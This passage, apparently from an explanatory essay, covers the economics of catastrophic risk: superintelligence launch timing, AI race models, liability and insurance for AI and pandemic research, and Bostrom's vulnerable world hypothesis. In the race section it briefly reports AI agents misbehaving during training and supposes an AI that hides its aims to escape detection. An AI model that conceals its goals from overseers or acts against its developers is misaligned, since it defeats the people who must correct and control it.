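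Growth can also lower risk by making people willing to pay more for safety. At γ = 2, doubling everyone's consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 times yearly consumption. People who would once have given up 6 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death would now give up 13 per cent. Yearly risk might therefore rise as a society gets richer, then fall once it can afford strict safety measures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth could then be worth a higher yearly risk, because society would spend fewer years in danger.

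According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model ties risk to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect risks to fall as people get richer. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* partly defends the model on the grounds that ideas on paper harm nobody until someone builds the technology. This defence is weaker for AI and engineered viruses, which a laboratory may have to build in order to study.

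People also disagree about how stopping growth would affect the risk. A reader commenting on an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* imagined growth stopping for 1,000 years. In the draft's model, the yearly risk would stay constant, but the reader expected it to fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The model fits technologies such as nuclear arsenals, which would remain dangerous without growth, while the reader's view fits technologies that nobody has built yet, such as an AI that people could lose control of.

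The argument for speed also assumes that governments turn wealth into safety. In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough. This exception is serious because protection from global catastrophe is a public good, which countries tend to undersupply. Their result is also for "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technology speeds up together, so it does not support speeding up AI while vaccines, safety research and lawmaking continue at their old pace.

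### Learning by waiting and learning by using

A government can also introduce a technology gradually and learn from the results. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that might turn out to be harmful, where some of the harm would be irreversible. People learn about the danger over time, so the best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once it looks safe. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

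Joshua Gans (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumed that regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI. Under that assumption, delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harms, so faster adoption is usually better, especially if people can later withdraw the technology.

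The case for waiting depends on the assumption that flaws can be found without widespread use. A two-year delay helps if laboratory tests can reveal a flaw in that time, but it provides no information about a flaw that appears only when millions of people use the system. Gans's case against waiting is strong for problems such as biased hiring software, which show up in use and which a company can correct. It is weak for an existential catastrophe, because use provides a warning only if the same fault first causes smaller failures.

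### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts far more risk than Jones because he expects AI to extend life far more. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises average life expectancy when

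(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom uses it only as a starting point, since the choice is rarely between launching today and never launching. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk of a launch today is p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

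where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the part in square brackets is below 1, it is best to launch at once. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results.

| Reduction in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest delays fall in between.

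The formula's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 0.8 per cent of the population a year. Using this rate lengthens the delay in the middle row from about 9 years to nearly 20. The true answer lies between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes researchers will learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. He therefore tends to favour building it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before wide use, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly managed pause could drive the work to less careful countries, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump in ability when the pause ends. He does not recommend a particular policy.

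In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's decision in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to count only people alive today, a surprising choice for a writer known for stressing the value of future generations. Bostrom states this limit openly, and the forum version of his paper adds that the analysis he set aside "might never get done". Counting future generations would change the answer enormously. A year's delay means about 62 million deaths, but if we include Sagan's estimate of future lives, cutting the chance of extinction by just one in a million would save about eight times as many expected lives as the delay would lose.

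Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would trade a large risk of death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. One reason to take consent seriously is that average life expectancy can rise even when most people die. A deal that certainly killed 96 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would also raise the average, from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call it an improvement.

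The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a pause could make AI safe before a rival catches up. His example uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the leading laboratory would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of losing control. A rival would take a year longer, so the leading laboratory has 30 months before the rival catches up.

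In this example, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to meet a monthly limit on risk, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all the laboratory's computing power, the work takes about 17 months, so safety research must be at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed. At slightly higher productivity, a laboratory that did safety research first and development later would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, but customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

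If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down increase the chance of catastrophe. A rule reserving computing power for customers and safety work, for example, would raise it from 75 to 80 per cent, because dangerous models would stay in use for longer while the next ones arrived. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends largely on that number, and a government would have to act before knowing it.

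### What caution has cost in practice

The downside of caution is easier to study in older industries. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines what happened after jaw implants containing Teflon failed and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont defended itself successfully, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the legal risk outweighed the small profits. Patents on implants fell by about 36 per cent compared with other medical devices. Legal risk can therefore stop innovation even at companies that nobody has sued, though the fall in patents doesn't measure how many patients went without a useful implant.

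Drug regulation provides a longer record. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, and in 1962 the US Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Part of that fall would have happened anyway. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. If Britain is a fair comparison, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of about two.

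From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers and decide faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000.

Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 shows that caution can also kill people. The country shut down its reactors, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths over four years in cities with about 28 per cent of the population. It concludes that the shutdown killed more people than the accident.

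Some safety measures encourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research on new products, and that only very high costs were associated with less. After the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, research and patenting on substitutes increased sharply. The treaty created a market for substitutes that few customers would otherwise have paid extra for.

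These studies support faster approval of ordinary products, but they offer little guidance on technologies that could kill everyone. The quicker drug reviews saved at most 310,000 years of life. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average, an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 320,000 years of life, even without counting future generations. A new heart drug carries no risk of extinction, so its regulator can safely ignore this comparison. For an engineered virus or a frontier AI system, an extinction risk too small to measure could cancel out a benefit as large as that of the drug reform.

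## Why separate actors take too much risk, and what liability can correct

Jones and Bostrom ask how much risk a whole society should accept, but individual laboratories, companies and governments make the decisions. These actors often take more risk than is good for everyone, and some of them mean well. Liability laws, which make them pay for the harm they cause, can correct part of this problem but work worst for the largest disasters.

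### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose an experiment is worth $2 million to a laboratory and has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is ten deaths, or $100 million at the usual American value of $10 million per life. But the laboratory can't lose more than it owns. If it owns $500 million, its expected loss is only $500, so it goes ahead. Economists call the rest of the harm an externality, a cost that falls on people who didn't make the decision. Countries underfund protection against global catastrophes for a similar reason, since most of the benefit goes to others.

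In the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak near Pirbright, the government paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food, according to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent.

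### The unilateralist's curse

Too much risk can also come from people who care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a step that any one of several actors could take alone. Whether it is taken then depends on the most optimistic of them. If each of N actors has an independent chance p of misjudging a harmful step as worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for ruin in repeated gambles. If p is 5 per cent, this chance is 40 per cent with ten actors and 64 per cent with twenty. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

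Bostrom and his co-authors propose that each actor defer to the group, for example by following existing laws or holding a majority vote. If the ten actors voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour the step would be about 1 in 360,000. Actors who can't communicate can require a larger expected benefit before they act, because an actor who favours a step that nobody else has taken has probably overestimated its benefit.

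These figures assume that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same study, they will be right or wrong together. Ten actors are then hardly more dangerous than one, but having them vote on the decision gives no protection.

Deferring to the group can prevent a beneficial step when the group is wrong. Suppose a step would be beneficial but each of the ten actors has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing this. If they act independently, the chance that someone takes it is 97 per cent, but under a majority vote it is 5 per cent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought nobody should. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on such doubts about deferring. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better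 than those who failed.

The case for deferring is strongest when a step is irreversible, because a group that wrongly holds back can usually go ahead later. But if scientists defer only to their own country's laws, the most permissive country's laws set the limit for the whole world.

### Races

Competition can make actors cut safety even when they know the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

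A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

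*s* = µ / (*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (µ) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% |

The race is safer when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them, which is a reason for rivals to merge projects or sign treaties. It is also safer when skill does more than cutting corners to determine who wins.

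Information about capabilities can also increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. It reaches 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This result counts against making AI companies more open, but the model leaves out the main benefit of openness, that outsiders can spot dangers.

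Some developers make their caution depend on what their rivals do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites an Anthropic provision that would let a developer lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without such safeguards.

One reader objected in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, that developers need some safety for their AI to work at all. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support this, since the company gave up weeks of training after its agents misbehaved. But this motive covers only faults that hurt the developer while there is still time to fix them, and an AI that hid its aims might show no such faults.

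Calling AI development a race may also help to create one. If two governments at *e* = 0.5 each came to believe that the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, the chance of a disaster in the table would rise from zero to 50 per cent, even though the technology had not changed. The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, but companies that expect to share a market have less reason to take risks.

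### Making actors pay

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a factory has a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 billion accident, and an $800,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm, so under strict liability a company that can pay $1 billion will buy it.

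A company with only $100 million in assets will not take a precaution that lowers its expected liability payment by just $500,000 if the precaution costs more than that. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, so it takes too little care and takes on too many dangerous projects. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim.

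Shavell found that a negligence rule works better than strict liability when companies have few assets. In this example, the careful company would avoid all liability and save $1 million, so it would buy the precaution. However, a court must decide which precautions were reasonable, which is hard when the technology is new.

Governments can also require insurance, so that a company pays for the expected harm in advance. Few companies would buy enough voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that they could never have paid. But insurance makes people careful only if the insurer can check what they do. An insurer can easily verify that a power plant has a safety device, but not how well the plant trains its operators. Shavell showed that if insurers can't observe care at all, a fully insured company has no financial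 reason to take any.

### How nuclear operators insure each other

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to have insurance and limits what they must pay after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the figures. Each site has $500 million of private insurance, for which a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total. With the private insurance and a possible 5 per cent surcharge, the total available is just over $16 billion. Congress decides whether to provide more. The law now runs until the end of 2065.

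Only reactors of at least 100 megawatts contribute to the shared layer (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so very small new designs would be exempt.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of coverage, so the accident did not draw on the shared layer. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident, including dismantling the plant, at more than 20 trillion yen, several times the whole American pool.

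Sharing the cost gives every operator a reason to care about safety at other plants. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that operators don't have to set the shared money aside beforehand, so the industry carries a large uninsured risk. They instead suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a disaster happens.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear liability and insurance system to AI. Alongside regulation, clear liability and compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to study the dangers and press for safer designs. But costs would be harder to spread in AI, because the nuclear pool covers 95 reactors, whereas three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

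### Insuring research that could start a pandemic

Farquhar and colleagues would require laboratories to buy liability insurance, as part of their grants, for experiments like those on H5N1 bird flu. A funder would then compare the scientific value of the work with its full cost, including the danger to the public. Scientists would still choose the projects, with specialists pricing the risk. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) made an earlier version of this proposal in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*. They asked legislatures to make laboratories strictly liable and governments to raise research budgets to cover the premiums.

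Alternatively, they suggest that a public body could estimate the risk and charge the laboratory. A charge could cover deliberate misuse, for which courts would struggle to hold anyone liable. If terrorists used a published result, it would be hard to prove which laboratory's paper had helped them.

The premium would be hard to set because estimates of the risk differ so widely. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 17 million people, imply an expected cost of $17 billion a year for one laboratory. With the same death toll, Fouchier's estimate implies about $5,000. A premium based on the critics' figures would in effect ban the research, while one based on Fouchier's would hardly affect it. Insurers have a stronger incentive than the laboratory to estimate the risk accurately, because they would lose money if they priced it too low. But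 at odds of 1 in 10,000 a year, an insurer could charge far too little for decades before finding out.

No insurer could pay for a pandemic in full, so Farquhar and colleagues accept a cap on liability. With a cap of $10 billion, the critics' figures would give an affordable premium of $1 million a year, but that is only 1/17,000 of the expected harm. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider regulators essential for the most extreme risks.

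### Punitive damages for smaller AI accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should use punitive damages in cases of smaller harm to make developers pay early for the risk of harms too large for anyone to pay for. (Tort law is the law on compensation for injuries.) If an AI system caused a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, its developer would pay for both the victims' losses and the larger risk it had taken.

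Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If related smaller accidents happen once in a hundred years, each must carry punitive damages of $1 billion to cover that expected harm, which a large company could pay. But if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the damages would have to be $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, so most would again be judgment-proof.

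Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that smaller accidents related to the catastrophe may be hard to find. Weil himself accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly if there is unlikely to be any warning before a catastrophe. He adds that it would not be feasible to make a laboratory pay for harm that results when its progress makes rivals hurry.

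Companies might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledged this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Courts would have to estimate this effect, which researchers don't yet know how to measure. Companies facing billions in damages would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, whereas confidential reporting in aviation has led people to disclose them.

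### What lawmakers and insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have moved in different directions. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. A separate directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, in products they put on the market after December 9, 2026. In the US Senate, Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 to let people sue AI developers under product liability law, while Cynthia Lummis introduced one to protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. Since January 2026, defendants in California have been unable to escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. None of these measures requires developers to insure against a catastrophe. In a February 2026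 talk at Harvard College, Weil was still arguing for such a requirement, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities.

Insurers are dividing AI risks into those they will cover and those they won't. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley filed its own. But Armilla launched AI liability cover backed by the Lloyd's market in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) entered the AI insurance market that July. Leung and colleagues relied on what insurers say publicly, so their comparison does not show which claims insurers would pay.

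Most of the risk from AI agents still falls under older insurance policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to Trout and colleagues. Premiums for these policies don't depend on how safely a customer uses AI, so they give the customer no reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they pooled data and agreed on standards. Trout works for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in that market.

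Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of customers at once. For the worst cases, such as a loss of control, Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, government support and a fund that developers own jointly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state support could let companies keep their profits while the public bears the losses. A government could charge companies for its support, but it too could not pay after an existential catastrophe.

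### The case against liability

Companies and laboratories rarely receive all the benefits of their work, so making them pay for all the harm can stop projects that are worth doing. Suppose a vaccine project would bring the world $100 million in benefits and $10 million in expected harm, but its laboratory would receive only $5 million of the benefits. Society would gain a net $90 million, but the laboratory would abandon the project if it had to pay for all the harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose larger research budgets to prevent this.

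Legal uncertainty can stop useful work even where no court would award damages, much as suppliers stopped providing materials for medical implants after the lawsuits against DuPont. Farquhar and colleagues warn of the same effect if laboratories can't tell when they would be liable for someone else's misuse of their results. Risk assessments also take time and money, so they would begin with only the most dangerous experiments. Researchers might move to countries with looser rules, but many would want to stay at leading laboratories, and journals could ask for proof of insurance before publishing.

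For AI, the comparison is less one-sided, because uncertainty about who will pay also slows adoption. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions, and another in which more than 90 per cent wanted insurance designed for AI. Clear liability backed by insurance could speed up ordinary uses while making reckless ones more expensive.

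Lawyers who favour liability disagree about how much governments should rely on it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on others. His case is strong for accidents that a company could survive and pay for. But the threat of a lawsuit deters nobody from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt every insurer or leave no working courts, so governments need rules that apply before anyone takes the risk.

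## Surveillance of individuals and the vulnerable world hypothesis

The threat of a lawsuit also would not deter somewho wants a catastrophe to happen. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what societies would have to do if a new technology gave such people the means to cause one. His answer involves watching everyone, which is why the paper is so controversial.

### Drawing balls from an urn

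Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

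Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they hadn't required rare materials. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found a way to make a nuclear weapon from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell colleagues why they should stop publishing, and other physicists would eventually have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing them. In his pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

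A real black ball might look implausible until someone understood the science. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Fire would be almost unknown there, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist who worked this out could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

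### What the hypothesis states

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose their actions. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

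Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom set the threshold at a global catastrophe rather than an existential one because people might reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent disasters well short of extinction.

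He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something enormously destructive | A nuclear war in which whoever strikes first is safe |
| 2b | Very many people gain from an act that does slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
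| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strangelets |

Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a pathogen that would kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

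### Why Bostrom thinks other remedies are partial

Halting technological development would mean stopping invention everywhere, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He favours giving up only a few especially dangerous lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and developing protective technologies before the weapons they guard against. If attack remains easier than defence, however, these measures would only delay the danger.

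Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the number of would-be destroyers would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how powerful a black ball would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and each factor of ten is about equally likely. Halving the number of destroyers prevents devastation only if the original number could have caused it and half that number could not. This is true only within a twofold range of destructive power. The full range, from a million deaths per person to eight billion, spans a factor of 8,000, so the twofold range covers about 8 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale (log 2 / log 8,000).

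Punishment can't deter people who are willing to die. Controls on materials work for uranium but would fail for glass and batteries, which are already everywhere. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the discovery. Bostrom concludes that only preventive policing and stronger global governance offer general protection. Preventive policing means monitoring people closely enough to stop crimes before they happen, while global governance would have to be strong enough to hold states to an agreement. Policing is the main remedy for Type 1 vulnerabilities and governance for Type 2a, but Type 1 may need both, since a fatal pathogen could come from a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

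### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive preventive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an 18th-century prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways people could use such a system.

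Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For today's 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion, just under 1 per cent of current world output, which is around $120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019, the same cost per person would have come to about 1.2 per cent.

A budget of $140 per person would be enough only if software did nearly all the watching. Staffing one desk day and night takes about five full-time workers. If each desk covered 1,000 people, its budget would be $140,000, or $28,000 per worker with nothing left for tags, data storage or police. In the poorest countries, $140 would also be a large share of output per person, which is only a few hundred dollars. Richer countries would have to pay for them, because the system can't have gaps.

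Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He argues that the protection it would provide is a reason in favour of such powers, and a stronger one the more probable the hypothesis is. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories.

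Bostrom's remarks on timing come closer to advocacy. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain a new method of mass destruction within days of its discovery. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it.

Bostrom also says almost nothing in the paper about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government, on the grounds that they are already well known. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in a 2018 blog post about an early version of the paper, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had looked for benefits of stronger government that others had missed, and Hanson thought someone should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms.

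### False alarms

Bostrom finds it plausible that no punishment would deter more than one person in a million from trying to destroy civilization. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the monitoring system wrongly flagged just 0.01 per cent of innocent people each year, it would flag about 800,000 of them. Even if it also caught all 8,000 would-be destroyers, 99 out of every 100 people flagged would be innocent.

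Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is almost exactly this ratio. The world's prisons hold about 11 million people, so jailing everyone flagged would double the prison population in about 14 years.

An error rate of 0.01 per cent a year is also extremely hard to achieve. Software that judged each person once every waking minute would make about 350,000 judgements per person per year, so it could raise a false alarm only once in 3.5 billion judgements. At one in a million, there would be 2.8 billion false alarms a year. An affordable staff of about 260,000 officers could review them all, spending ten minutes on each. But to reduce the false alarms to the 800,000 that the error rate allows, they would have to dismiss all but one in 3,500. Each officer would meet a real plotter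 about once in 32 years, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

A system that caught 99 per cent of the 8,000 plotters would still leave 80 at large. If each could destroy one city, the world might lose 80 cities. If any one of them could kill everybody, a 90 per cent chance of catching them all would require the chance of missing each plotter to be below one in 76,000. Lowering the software's threshold for flagging people would reduce the misses but add to the false alarms.

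Police could accept these numbers if an alarm led to something mild, such as a telephone call, a visit or a temporary ban on buying certain equipment. Mild responses work when an attack takes months to prepare. But if someone could assemble a weapon in an afternoon, police would have no time for a careful check and would have to use force against people who were 99 per cent likely to be innocent.

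### How many people want mass destruction

The figure of one in a million is a guess, and sceptics doubt that lone attackers are becoming more dangerous. Hanson had seen no data series showing that individuals or small groups can do more harm than before. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups. Hanson also warns that planning around extreme but unlikely cases tends to produce bad policy.

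These are good reasons to doubt that the danger is already growing. They are weak evidence about a technology that nobody has invented, because there would be no trend before the first black ball.

Airline crashes provide some evidence about motives. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed their planes in Namibia in 2013 and in France in 2015, killing 183 people including themselves. The world had roughly 300,000 airline pilots, whom employers had screened, so two cases in a decade is about seven pilots in a million. Killing a planeload of strangers is very different from wanting to end civilisation, but the comparison suggests that one in a million is not an absurd figure for people willing to commit mass murder at the cost of their own lives.

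Would-be destroyers also need the skill and persistence to succeed. If only one in a thousand had both, the 8,000 would shrink to eight. Eight nuclear bombs would be a disaster but fall short of Bostrom's threshold, while eight people who could each release a pathogen that killed billions would still be far too many. The case for universal surveillance therefore depends much more on how destructive a single act could be than on how many people are malicious.

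### Creating enemies

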